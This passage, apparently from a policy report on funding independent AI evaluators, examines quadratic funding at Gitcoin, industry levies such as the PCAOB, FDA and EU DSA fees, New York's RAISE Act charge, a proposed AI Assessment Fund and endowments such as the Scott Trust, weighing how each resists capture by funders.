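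Quadratic voting, in which a voter's power grows with the square root of the tokens they spend, has a similar weakness. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) calculates that an attacker could match the honest votes at Uniswap, a cryptocurrency project whose token holders vote on decisions, with about $75,000 spread over many wallets. The same money in one wallet would provide only 0.4 percent of the necessary power.

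### The defences and their costs

Identity checks are the obvious defence against fake accounts. In Gitcoin's October 2025 round, donors needed a minimum score from Passport, a service that looks for signs that an account belongs to a real person, and gifts of $1 or less earned no match. These rules can cost honest projects money. According to a forum exchange under Gitcoin's *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results* (2025), the software project Recon ranked fifth in the amount donated but 28th in matching money. The organisers explained that only nine of its gifts, worth about $150, were eligible for a match.

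Identity checks also wouldn't stop a lab from reimbursing 100 real employees for gifts of $100 each. Buterin and colleagues argue that groups of colluding donors tend to break up because each member gains by secretly not giving. If 100 people give $1,000 each to a project that shares its income among them, and the formula is again scaled to a tenth, each gets back $10,000. A member who secretly gives nothing still gets $9,801 and saves $1,000. This incentive offers little protection against a lab that reimburses its staff, because they save nothing by withholding their gifts and may fear for their jobs if they do.

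A second defence limits the match any pair of donors can earn for a project. In *Pairwise coordination subsidies*, Buterin proposed multiplying each pair's match by M/(M + T), where T measures how much the two donors have given to the same projects and the organiser chooses M. No pair can bring in more than twice M. If M is $100 and two accounts give $1 million each to the same project, the limit cuts their match from $2 million to just under $200.

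The limit is effective against a few rich accounts but not against many small ones. In the worked example, it would halve the match for both the 100 real donors and the lab's 100 fake donors, because their gifts look the same. It also penalises people who honestly agree, such as donors who support every environmental project, which worried commenters on Buterin's proposal. Buterin conceded that the limit discriminates against strong preferences, but replied that close-knit groups already have other ways to cooperate and so need the subsidy less.

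A later design discounts clusters of donors. It builds on *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding* (Miller, Weyl and Erichsen, 2023). The organiser sorts donors into groups, and a project's match grows when people from different groups support it. Gitcoin treats everyone who gave to the same project as a group, so donors who support only one project have much less effect on the match. Four of Recon's nine eligible gifts came from such donors.

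This would weaken the lab's attack if its accounts gave only to the favoured evaluator. But it would also discount donations from real people who care only about that evaluator, and the lab could adapt by having its accounts make small donations to other projects too. One round manager complained to Miller and colleagues that donors who independently reach the same conclusions lose influence.

All eight managers nevertheless thought the cluster discount distributed money better than the plain formula, although half worried that it gave people less reason to take part. Eight interviews by the discount's designers are weak evidence, but the managers' choices are more convincing. Of the 38 rounds on Gitcoin after the discount became available in late 2023, 32 used it alone or blended with the plain formula, and those rounds accounted for about $4 million of the $4.5 million distributed.

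Organisers can also cap each project's match. In the larger of two quadratic rounds in October 2025, ten projects reached a cap of $10,000. One of them had 604 donors and another had 29, but both received the same match because further support added nothing once a project reached the cap. *Mechanisms to Prevent Sybil Attacks in On-Chain Quadratic Funding Grants* discusses a fee that rises with the gifts a project receives, for example to 40 percent above a set amount, but notes that this also discourages honest giving.

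Two other defences fit AI evaluation badly. Encrypting contributors' choices, as Gitcoin did in a 2025 round on privacy, makes it harder for a briber to check that the people it paid gave as agreed. But an evaluator that didn't know who had supported it could not disclose its funders. Buterin and colleagues also suggest negative gifts, which let people pay to reduce the funding of a project they consider fraudulent, but a lab could use them to reduce its critics' funding.

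### Gitcoin's record

Gitcoin has by far the longest record. Its first round, in 2019, distributed $38,000, and its fifteenth distributed $4.4 million, according to *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding*. The table combines figures from *Gitcoin Grants Round 6 Retrospective*, Gitcoin's brief on round 9, and *GG24 OSS QF on Giveth Retrospective*, which compares the three latest rounds.

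| Round | Donors | Gifts | Matching pool | Pool as share of all the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (2020) | 1,526 | $227,847 | $175,000 | 43% |
| 9 (2021) | over 12,000 | about $1.3 million | $500,000 | about 28% |
| 22 (late 2024) | 28,190 | $294,972 | $1,518,000 | 84% |
| 23 (April 2025) | 9,991 | $95,278 | $600,000 | 86% |
| 24 (October 2025) | 1,286 | $36,657 | $300,000 | 89% |

Donor numbers fell by 95 percent in the year to October 2025, partly because fewer projects could take part and the quadratic rounds had moved to another platform, Giveth. Giveth's team also blames donor fatigue and unsettled cryptocurrency markets. The last column matters more for capture. The public supplied most of the money in round 9, but by 2025 nearly 90 percent came from the matching pool.

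Fake accounts were common while the programme was growing. Bernardineli (2021), in *Sybil Report on Gitcoin Grants Rounds 12*, reports that Gitcoin flagged 27.9 percent of users as suspect, and that these users made 21.7 percent of the gifts. The estimated rate was 2.6 times the previous round's, with a range of 1.6 to 5.1. Two rounds later, in 2022, Gitcoin's *GR14 Governance Brief* counted 16,073 suspect accounts among 44,886 donors. The suspect accounts had made 27 percent of the gifts, and Gitcoin estimated that it had avoided a "fraud tax" of $879,000.

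A flag does not prove fraud, and Gitcoin planned to check whether its detection model was overfitted. Gitcoin also thought that a very large portion of the suspects were hoping to qualify for giveaways of new cryptocurrency tokens rather than trying to influence how the matching pool was divided. A round for AI evaluators would attract fewer such people, but labs would have a reason to cheat that makers of free software tools rarely have.

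Collusion is harder to count. Pasquini found that at least 20 percent of gifts between project teams were mutual, though some teams may just have admired each other's work. Pasquini also showed that repeated rounds can keep an exchange of favours going, because a team that fails to return a gift can lose support in the next round. AI evaluators mostly know one another, so they could easily fall into the same habit.

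### Why Gitcoin changed its methods

Fraud was only one of the reasons Gitcoin gave up the plain formula. Six of the eight managers whom Miller and colleagues interviewed said that it favoured the most popular projects, and many called it a popularity contest. One manager explained that donors had no time to read every description, so what counted was "how many people are able to recall your project's name". In partial defence of the formula, the same manager said that a project that promotes itself loudly may succeed once or twice, but donors drop it if it does not deliver.

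The cluster discount reduced the problem but did not remove it. In April 2025 Gitcoin ran its first round that also rewarded past work. Gitcoin (2026) explains that quadratic funding is good at finding new projects but gives limited support to mature ones with a proven record. So thirty established projects received at least $10,000 each, and 61 selected voters decided which measures of impact should be used to divide another $300,000.

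By October 2025 Gitcoin was using six funding methods at once, and quadratic funding accounted for only $300,000 of about $1.8 million in funding. One of the two quadratic rounds covered technical standards and infrastructure, and its money was concentrated on analytics and other visible tools. Gitcoin reports that quadratic funding alone is "insufficient for reaching deeper, less visible layers" of infrastructure. Fraud seems to have been a smaller worry by then, because after the organisers applied the cluster discount, a manual search for remaining fake donors made no practical difference to the results.

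Gitcoin's priorities have also changed. It closed its main grants unit in 2025. After calculating how much it could have earned by investing in earlier grantees, it announced that it would look for promising projects to invest in (Gitcoin, 2025). It still had $17 million and planned another round, but a project that relied on its matching money would now depend on a sponsor looking for profits.

### Rounds for AI safety

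Nobody seems to have run a quadratic funding round for AI evaluators yet. The nearest case is a $200,000 round that the funding platform Manifund ran for projects in the effective altruism community. In *Announcing the USD200k EA Community Choice*, Manifund invited anyone interested in a similar round for "technical AI safety projects" to get in touch.

For AI safety, Manifund has relied on experts, each of whom has at least $100,000 to give away. Manifund had raised $2.25 million for this programme in 2025, about eleven times the size of its quadratic round. *Regranting in 2026* says that three of these experts gave the evaluator Apollo Research $335,000 in late 2023, when it was a few months old. Experts may understand such a group better than the public does, but three people made a decision that quadratic funding would have left to many donors.

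### Would it protect evaluators?

The formula protects well against any one small donor and, if the identity checks work, against an openly declared gift from a lab. It protects much less against the sponsor who supplies the matching pool. Buterin and colleagues expected a philanthropist to want a say in which projects could take part. If a single philanthropist supplies the pool and admits only evaluators that study the loss of control over AI, the public can choose among those evaluators but cannot direct the pool's money to research on fraud or discrimination.

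A sponsor may also use a round to recruit. Giveth's *Stellar Community Launch QF Round Results & Wrap-up* (2025) describes a pool of about $50,000 from the Stellar Development Foundation, which supports a cryptocurrency network. The foundation also used the round to look for future leaders of its local chapters. A lab that sponsored a round for evaluators could learn which of them to hire.

Supporters of quadratic funding would reply that an ordinary grant gives the philanthropist even more power. Buterin and colleagues recommend the method for news because a government or donor could support good journalism without influencing its content, or appearing to. The sponsor indeed can't adjust the division of the money after a report it dislikes, but it can still cut the next pool or change who may enter. Having several sponsors with different interests would help, and Gitcoin's partners provided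 about a third of the money in October 2025.

The public's taste for visible work would probably be a bigger problem for AI evaluators than for software projects. METR's embedded staff spent weeks working with internal data that Anthropic then largely redacted, and few small donors could judge the quality of that work. An alarming headline about a chatbot is much easier to understand. Evaluators might therefore exaggerate dangers to please the public, just as they might play them down to please a lab. The argument that donors eventually abandon loud but useless projects is also weaker for evaluators. Software users notice when a program doesn't work, but nobody can easily check a report on whether a model would escape human control.

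*Some thoughts on quadratic funding*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, argues that its drawbacks make quadratic funding generally unattractive for philanthropy. That may be too sweeping, because donors who know little about evaluators may still have sensible views about which dangers deserve more study. A philanthropist who funds only like-minded groups has no other easy way to learn those views. A quadratic round could let the public choose among proposed tests, and a fund with expert managers could choose who carries them out.

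Quadratic funding provides irregular income, which is another reason to use it for separate tests. Buterin was already concerned about the stability of projects' income in 2020, and Gitcoin's quadratic pool later shrank by 80 percent in a year. Even if the pool and the rival's gifts stayed the same, the popular evaluator in the worked example would see its match fall from $80,500 to $50,500 if it lost half its donors. An evaluator can postpone a test when a round goes badly, but it needs steadier money to keep staff who know how to run tests.

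## Levies and pooled industry funds: case histories

Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and losses from its investors. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, say Andersen did so because it did not want to risk the millions it also earned from Enron in consulting fees. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work.

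The two sums together came to well under 1 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue. By DeAngelo's reasoning, a scandal would hurt a firm of that size far more than losing Enron would. But Enron mattered much more to the Houston office that signed its accounts. When Carl Bass, one of Andersen's experts on accounting rules, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took Bass off its work for the company. The risk of losing other clients was not enough to make the Houston partners speak up. After the scandal was exposed, Andersen did lose those clients, as the theory predicts, and the firm collapsed in 2002.

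In early 2001, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes American accounting rules, relied on sales of its publications and on voluntary gifts from companies and audit firms. A foundation that oversaw international accounting rules was raising money the same way and had asked Enron for $500,000 over five years. That February, Andersen's lead partner on the Enron account wrote in an email that Enron wanted to know whether such a gift would bring it any access to the rule-making.

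### What the 2002 reform changed

In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which replaced the gifts to FASB with a compulsory fee on companies whose shares trade in the United States. A second such fee funds a new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and can punish them. Each company pays according to its market value, and since 2010 brokers have also paid a share.

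Under the Act, companies still pay for their own audits, but directors who are independent of a company's managers must now hire the auditor. The levy funds the overseer, whose inspectors re-examine a sample of each audit firm's work, much like the back-checkers in Gujarat.

These inspections seem to help. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux 2016) compares foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not because their governments kept its inspectors out. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might not survive and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Governments did not choose at random whether to admit inspectors, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a randomized trial.

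In the early 1990s, before the reform, FASB proposed that companies count share options given to staff as an expense, which would have lowered reported profits. Companies protested, the Senate condemned the idea by 88 votes to 9, and FASB retreated. It tried again in 2004, when it no longer needed the companies' gifts. The House of Representatives voted 312 to 111 to restrict the rule, but FASB went ahead. The new funding may not fully explain why, because the Enron scandal had changed public opinion in the meantime. In 2009, despite the new funding, FASB gave way within about three weeks when members of Congress demanded looser rules on how banks value their assets.

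A levy also doesn't stop a regulator's staff from wanting jobs at the firms they oversee. Between 2015 and 2017, people at the PCAOB leaked confidential lists of forthcoming inspections to KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms. One of the leakers was hoping for a job at KPMG. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

### Who controls the overseer's budget

The PCAOB drafts its own budget and sets its fee to match. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the stock market, must approve both and also appoints the PCAOB's board. The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) describes the process for 2026. The PCAOB sent an outline of its plans in March 2025, and the SEC replied with guidance. The PCAOB then sent a draft, which the SEC returned with a letter in November. The board adopted its final budget in December,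 and the SEC approved it in January, after the board had had ten months to find out what the SEC would accept.

The PCAOB's budget fell from $399.7 million in 2025 (SEC, 2024) to $362.1 million in 2026 (Ho, 2026), and its fee fell from $374.9 million to $306.0 million. The PCAOB expected to lose 47 of its 864 staff over 2026, according to Thomson Reuters. The board had offered to cut its members' salaries by 20 percent, but the final cuts were 52 percent for the chair and 42 percent for the others (CFO Brew, 2026). For 2027 the board has approved a budget of $350 million, which still needs the SEC's approval (Umesh, 2026).

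There are legitimate reasons to cut the PCAOB's budget. Its chair had earned $672,676 a year, and somebody has to stop a body with a guaranteed income from overspending. King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026) quotes the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, as saying that the fee "functions as a tax" on public companies. But the people who can cut an overseer's budget can also do it for other reasons, and an overseer that expects a cut may avoid conflict with them.

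The White House has limited control over the budget of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Its budget office applies automatic federal spending limits to the PCAOB, although the money comes from companies. The limits froze 5.7 percent of the 2026 budget, or $20.6 million, which the PCAOB gets back the following year.

Congress has the most power over both bodies. Section 109 of the Act exempts them from Congress's yearly authorisation of public money, so Congress cannot cut off their funding by doing nothing, but it can still change the law. In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have moved the PCAOB's work into the SEC and, as Ho (2025) explains, ended the fees. The PCAOB survived because the Senate parliamentarian decided, according to the Journal of Accountancy, that this part of the bill was a policy change and would need 60 votes.

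Control over appointments may matter more than money. Cohn (2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*) reported in August that the PCAOB was about to close its office for investors' interests. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* describes a proposal to drop a rule requiring the largest audit firms to bring in an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls. The new board may sincerely think the office and the rule are unnecessary. Either way, a fixed fee could not prevent such changes, because it funds whatever the board decides to do.

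Under the American levy, therefore, no company can punish the PCAOB by withholding its share, as the economic models predict. The danger now is that companies that dislike its work can jointly lobby the SEC or Congress.

### Two research funds

Pooled funds without a levy have a more mixed history. The Health Effects Institute, a nonprofit in Boston, has studied the harm done by air pollution since 1980. For most of that time the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has paid about half of its core budget, and vehicle and engine makers have paid the other half. The large American tobacco companies set up their fund, the Council for Tobacco Research, in 1954, originally under another name. They did so on the advice of a public relations firm, soon after experiments had linked smoking to cancer. The council spent around $300 million over four decades.

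In 2000 the Institute published a report that supported stricter limits on air pollution, although vehicle makers had helped to pay for it. The report reexamined a 1993 Harvard study, which found that death rates were 26 percent higher in the most polluted of six American cities than in the least polluted, after allowing for smoking and other differences between residents. The EPA relied on this study when it tightened its limits on fine particles in 1997, and industry groups demanded the underlying data. Harvard and the Institute agreed that a new team would check the confidential records and repeat the analysis. The new team put the difference at 28 percent.

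Two years later, the other side was embarrassed when researchers found that a setting in a common statistics program had exaggerated the results of a large study of American cities. The Institute had funded the study, and the EPA was using it. The corrected estimate of the effect on daily deaths was about a third lower, and the Institute published the revised analyses.

The Council's scientists were not obviously dishonest either. A board of respected researchers chose most of the grants, and recipients could publish what they found. In a 1989 survey by Cummings and colleagues, *What Scientists Funded by the Tobacco Industry Believe About the Hazards of Cigarette Smoking*, more than 90 percent of the recipients who replied thought that smoking was addictive and caused serious, often fatal diseases. But much of their work concerned the general biology of cancer and heart disease, and little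 of it tested whether cigarettes were to blame. The companies could nonetheless point to all of it as proof that the question was still open.

The companies' lawyers also picked some "special projects" without the scientists' review, partly to find witnesses for lawsuits. The companies closed the Council under their 1998 settlements with the states. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had run a decades-long fraud and that the Council had been part of it.

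| | Health Effects Institute | Council for Tobacco Research |
|---|---|---|
| Payers | A regulator and the industry it regulates | The industry alone |
| Each company's share | By sales | By sales |
| Who chose the studies | A research committee, after open competition | A scientific board, but lawyers for the special projects |
| Who checked the results | A separate committee, whose comments appear with each report | Journals, if the researchers published |
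| Main use of the results | Evidence for air-quality rules | Public relations and the defence of lawsuits |

The Institute probably did better than the cigarette makers' fund because one of its funders had the opposite interest to the others, nobody could bypass its committees, and people who had not chosen a study had to review it in public. Both funds had a fixed formula for contributions and a board of reputable scientists, so those features do not explain the difference. The cigarette makers competed for customers, but they all wanted the same answer about the dangers of smoking, and in Bernheim and Whinston's model, funders who want the same thing have the same effect as a single funder.

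Vehicle makers also had a legal reason to pay. The Clean Air Act required them to show that their emission controls did not create new health risks, and a shared institute could study such questions more cheaply and credibly than separate company laboratories. AI labs have less reason to want such an institute as long as they can release a model without one.

The two cases are not a fair experiment, because tobacco companies already had good evidence that their product killed people, while vehicle makers could hope to clean up theirs. Still, a fund for AI evaluators that only labs pay into would look more like the Council on the first row of the table, and its founders would have to find a counterweight to the labs elsewhere.

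### Drug companies and the deadlines they bargain for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a new medicine is safe and effective enough to sell. Since 1992 drug companies have paid it a fee for each application, now more than $4 million, along with yearly charges. These fees cover roughly two thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs. The FDA receives the money whatever it decides about a particular drug, so the levy looks as though it should resist capture well.

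Its weak point is that the law expires every five years. Before each renewal, FDA officials negotiate with the industry over what the fees will buy, and they send the agreed goals to Congress with the proposed law. The most important goals are deadlines, and the FDA promises to finish 90 percent of reviews on time, which now means about ten months for an ordinary drug and six for an urgent one. The FDA cannot easily abandon the negotiations, because it would have to dismiss many of its reviewers if Congress failed to renew the law.

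In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that FDA approvals bunched in the last weeks before the review deadline. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the final two months before the deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving the FDA's most serious warning. The withdrawal estimate is very uncertain because withdrawals are rare (95 percent confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8).

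FDA staff replied that the researchers had misclassified some drugs and that correcting the data made the link statistically insignificant. Carpenter's team revised its data and stood by the finding. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before the deadline. Difficult applications may both take longer and be riskier, which would explain some of this pattern without any rushing, but does not easily explain why the problems cluster just before the deadline and not after it.

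Other researchers found little sign that drugs became more dangerous overall. The government's auditors reported in 2002 that 3.1 percent of the new drugs approved in the eight years before the fees began were withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 3.5 percent of those approved in the eight years after. Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that faster approval had saved patients between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that patients had lost at most 56,000 to drugs that were later withdrawn.

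Both sets of findings can be true. The fees paid for more reviewers, which probably helped patients, but the deadlines led to some hurried decisions. Carpenter compared drugs approved near a deadline with drugs approved at other times, all under the fee system. We can therefore learn from the comparison about the terms the industry obtained, but little about the effect of industry money itself. A tax-funded agency with the same deadlines might make the same mistakes.

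The restrictions on spending are better evidence of the industry's hold over the FDA. For the first ten years, the FDA could use the fees only for work on approving drugs, not for monitoring their safety once patients were taking them. Congress relaxed this restriction in 2002 and dropped the time limits on fee-funded monitoring in 2007, after the painkiller Vioxx had left the market over heart attacks. The industry had no need to influence any individual verdict, because its fees paid for the work it wanted done, which was deciding whether drugs could go on sale, while safety monitoring had to compete for ordinary public money.

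This partly supports the suspicion about renegotiated levies. Industry did gain influence over speed and scope, but many patients, including AIDS activists, also wanted speed, and Congress had to agree each time. Mitchell, Trivedi and Bach (2022) are more critical, arguing in *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act* that successive renewals lowered the standards for approval and gave companies a larger part in the FDA's decisions. Because the renewal bills have to pass by a fixed date, they are an attractive place to attach such changes.

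A levy for AI evaluators could avoid the problem by having no expiry date, so that labs would have to win a vote to change it and could not just wait for it to lapse. The law should also keep labs out of any talks about how long an evaluation may take or which dangers it may cover. A promise to finish every evaluation within four weeks, for example, would help a lab meet its launch date but leave evaluators too little time with the models that need the most testing.

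### The European fee on large platforms

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must assess the risks they create and pay the European Commission a yearly fee for supervising them. The Commission estimates its costs for the coming year and divides them among the services, charging more to those with more users, so a service's fee doesn't depend on its relationship with its supervisors.

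Euronews (2025) reports that no company has to pay more than 0.05 percent of its worldwide profit in the previous year. A company that made €10 billion would pay at most €5 million, and one that made a loss would pay nothing. Snapchat's owner told BNN Bloomberg (2023) that it would not have to pay. Meta and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, complained that loss-making companies paid nothing even if they had more users or made more work for the regulator, according to Techzine's *X and Amazon pay approximately no supervisory fee for European DSA*.

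Meta and TikTok sued, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's decisions setting the 2023 fees for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025), a press release on the judgments, explains that the Commission made a procedural error by setting out its method of counting users in the decisions addressed to each company instead of in a separate general regulation. The judges found nothing wrong with the duty to pay. They left the fees in force for up to 12 months after the judgments become final, to give the Commission time to adopt the method correctly.

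Both judgments are under appeal, and more cases have followed. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) lists eleven. In the newest cases, the companies object to how the Commission counts users and to its use of a whole group's profits, according to MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026).

Yet every company paid its 2025 fee on time, including those that were suing, according to the Commission's report. The fees totalled €54.8 million. This is a large advantage over a voluntary fund, where a company with a grievance would probably have stopped paying while it argued. The arrangement also provides some protection against waste. The Commission spent only €42.6 million of the €58.2 million it had expected to spend in 2025, partly because it hired staff later than planned, and it must take the surplus into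 account when it calculates the costs for 2027.

The fee now applies to an AI lab. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (Slaughter and May, 2026). Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, lists the annual fee among the duties of such services. But OpenAI may owe little or nothing because the cap depends on profit, which is a very poor measure for young labs that spend heavily on growth.

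Like the American reform, the DSA uses its levy to pay the overseer. The platforms must also have independent audits every year, and each hires and pays its own auditor.

### New York's charge on AI developers

New York has gone further than the EU by charging AI developers specifically. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applies to the most advanced models, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

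Section 1428 of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as published by the New York State Senate, requires the Department of Financial Services to charge large AI developers "in pro rata shares" for all the direct and indirect costs of administering the law. A developer that has not paid its share may not develop, deploy or operate a model covered by the act in the state.

The clause does not cap profits or anything else, and it doesn't say what the shares should be proportional to. Suppose the new office costs $10 million a year and two developers have revenues of $45 billion and $5 billion. With equal shares, each would pay $5 million. With shares based on revenue, they would pay $9 million and $1 million. The department will probably choose the basis itself, since it has broad powers to make rules under the Act (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance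 Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Developers would have a reason to lobby over that choice, and if the department can revise it often, they will also have a reason to stay on good terms with the officials who supervise them.

New York's levy pays for administering the Act, which does not require an outside evaluation. Developers must publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how far evaluators were involved with a new model, but they still choose the evaluators. The levy covers reading the developers' reports, but using it to pay for testing the models would require another provision or a broad interpretation of this one.

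### The AI Assessment Fund

Koivula and Tlaie's proposal is meant for that second job. They want AI companies to pay into an AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators, as the central fund did in the Gujarat trial. Each company might contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, mostly data centres and their chips. The fund would then grow with the industry, whether or not it makes a profit.

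In July 2025 they calculated that this would come to between $10 million and $50 million for each of the top companies, based on capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion per company. They compared that amount with what a large American company pays for its audit.

Spending has since grown a lot. The table applies their rate to the forecasts that three companies gave investors in early 2026. The forecasts cover all capital spending, including Amazon's warehouses, so the contributions are upper limits.

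| Company | Forecast capital spending, 2026 | Contribution at 0.05 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $200 billion | $100 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $175–185 billion | $88–93 million |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $58–68 million |
| Together | $490–520 billion | $245–260 million |

Three companies alone could therefore provide about $250 million a year, over four times what the EU charges the platforms and not far below the PCAOB's budget. Evaluators would struggle to spend that much sensibly at first, so the rate could be much lower, or the fund could save part of the money for years when a company stops paying.

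Capital spending is also an awkward base because OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing, so a good part of the spending appears in the accounts of the companies that own the data centres. Amazon would pay the levy on chips that Anthropic uses, and Anthropic might pay very little. Basing each lab's levy on the computing it uses, owned or rented, would fix this. A lab that spent $20 billion a year on computing would owe $10 million. However, the fund would need to see the labs' contracts and avoid charging both the owner and the renter for the same chips.

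Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit to run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The nonprofit would set standards for evaluators, assign them to a different company after a fixed period and give them a protected way to report interference. But they do not specify who would appoint its board or who could dismiss it. Tlaie was a fellow at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' safety practices and might seek work from such a fund. That is one more reason to keep both evaluators and labs off the board.

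Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum could start the fund by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund, whose history is not entirely reassuring. The Forum announced the AI Safety Fund in October 2023, with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists, to pay for research on testing AI models. A separate nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, managed it at first, but the Forum took over after Meridian closed. Nothing suggests that grants have since become more favorable to the labs, but no rule prevented the fund from passing to a body that its own members control. A new fund should name an independent successor to its manager in advance.

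The plan's greatest weakness is that a company can leave. If Amazon dropped out of the fund in the table, about 40 percent of the money would go with it. The others would then be paying for scrutiny that a competitor avoided, and one departure could lead to several. The company that left could also deny evaluators access to its models, and the fund's savings could not restore that access. Even the threat of leaving could make a manager choose more lenient evaluators. Anthropic has said it would prefer pooled money to paying its own evaluator, but the pool would need other companies to stay as well.

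Contracts could reduce the danger by requiring every member to pay two years in advance and give two years' notice before leaving. The fund could then finish its current evaluations and have time to find other money. A payer with a different interest, such as an insurer or a public agency, would keep some income coming in and make it harder for the labs to act together. The EPA played this role at the Health Effects Institute. A law that made the contribution compulsory would do more than either measure. New York has shown that a state can write such a law, and the European platforms have paid their levies even while suing over them. Legislators could combine the compulsory charge in these levies with the proposed fund's assignment of evaluators, but the board would still need protection from whoever appoints it.

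## Endowments and long-term pledges: case histories

A company that leaves a voluntary fund stops paying into it. A donor who endows an evaluator has already paid, so a report that angers the donor doesn't reduce the evaluator's funding the following year. This works only if the donor gives up the money permanently. A pledge to pay every year for a decade may add up to the same amount, but the donor can threaten to break it.

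### The price of a permanent budget

An evaluator needs a $500 million endowment to spend $20 million a year at a 4 percent withdrawal rate ($20 million ÷ 0.04). The withdrawal rate has to stay below the return on investments because costs rise. If investments earn 7 percent a year and costs rise by 3 percent, the evaluator can keep withdrawing 4 percent indefinitely. But the cost of evaluating AI could easily rise faster, since newer models may need longer tests and more computing. If it rose by 20 percent a year, the $500 million would run out in the thirteenth year.

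A fixed spending rule stops trustees from emptying the fund, but it also cuts the budget whenever markets fall. If the endowment lost 30 percent of its value, a strict 4 percent rule would cut the budget from $20 million to $14 million. Many endowments therefore apply the percentage to their average value over several years. With a three-year average, the budget would first fall to $18 million, and the evaluator would have time to find other money before dismissing anyone.

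Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, lists a budget of $10 million for the American government institute that tests AI models, which he calls chronically underfunded, and £100 million for its British counterpart. At the same payout, a private evaluator would need an endowment of $250 million to match the American budget and, if the £100 million covers a single year, £2.5 billion to match the British one.

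These sums are large for a philanthropist but not for the industry. Two years of the proposed charge on the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet and Meta would fund a $500 million endowment. A legislature could then let the charge lapse, and the companies would have no payments left to withhold or renegotiate.

A founder with less money could fund an evaluator for a fixed term. At a 4 percent return, $162 million provides $20 million a year for ten years. Meta did something similar for its Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions on Facebook and Instagram. According to Wallsten, Meta put $130 million into a trust that it cannot revoke and added $150 million in 2022. The trustees select the board's members. But as the money runs down, a body that will need another gift has a reason to please potential donors, which again threatens its independence.

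### The Scott Trust and The Guardian

The Guardian, a British newspaper, has belonged to a trust since 1936. John Scott's father and brother had died within four months of each other in 1932, and inheritance tax on another death could have forced the family to sell the paper. The trust became a company in 2008. Its purpose, according to the Scott Trust's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2025), is to "secure the financial and editorial independence of the Guardian in perpetuity".

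Most of the Guardian's endowment came from selling Auto Trader, a profitable car-sales business that its parent company owned. The Guardian owes no outside donor for that money, so its position is easier than that of an evaluator with a living benefactor.

In the year to March 2025, the Guardian's newspaper business spent £24.3 million more cash than it took in, down from £36.5 million the year before. The shortfall was about 2 percent of the £1,246 million endowment, half of what a 4 percent spending rule would allow. Ponsford (2026), in *Guardian grows revenue to record £282m boosted by US operation*, reports that losses have kept falling and that the endowment reached £1.35 billion in March 2026. The endowment shrank by £29 million in the year to March 2025 and grew by about £100 million the following year, which shows that markets can affect its value much more than the newspaper's losses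 do.

In 2024–25, the group's revenue was £276 million, nearly two thirds of it from readers, and the endowment had to cover only the gap between revenue and costs. Even with the endowment, the Guardian announced in January 2016 that it would cut its running costs by a fifth, after the fund had lost roughly £100 million in half a year. An evaluator would depend on its endowment much more, because few people would pay to read its reports.

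The trust's directors choose their own successors. The twelve directors in 2025 included the Guardian's editor, Katharine Viner, and a member of the Scott family. They approve the large spending and investment plans but leave daily business to a separate board. The Scott Trust Endowment's *Performance Report* (2025) describes a further separation, which moved the investments into their own company. The managers who spend the money no longer look after the capital, which should make it harder for them to draw on it in a bad year.

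This arrangement insulates the trustees from advertisers and politicians, but also from staff. In December 2024, journalists at the Guardian and its Sunday sister paper, the Observer, went on strike against the trust's plan to sell the Observer to Tortoise Media, a much younger company. The trust completed the sale by April 2025 without giving the strikers or readers a vote. It says the deal brought the Observer new investment, and it received a stake in Tortoise, a seat on its board and a promise to respect the trust's editorial values. The trustees may well have been right to sell, since their stated purpose is to protect the Guardian and the Observer needed money.

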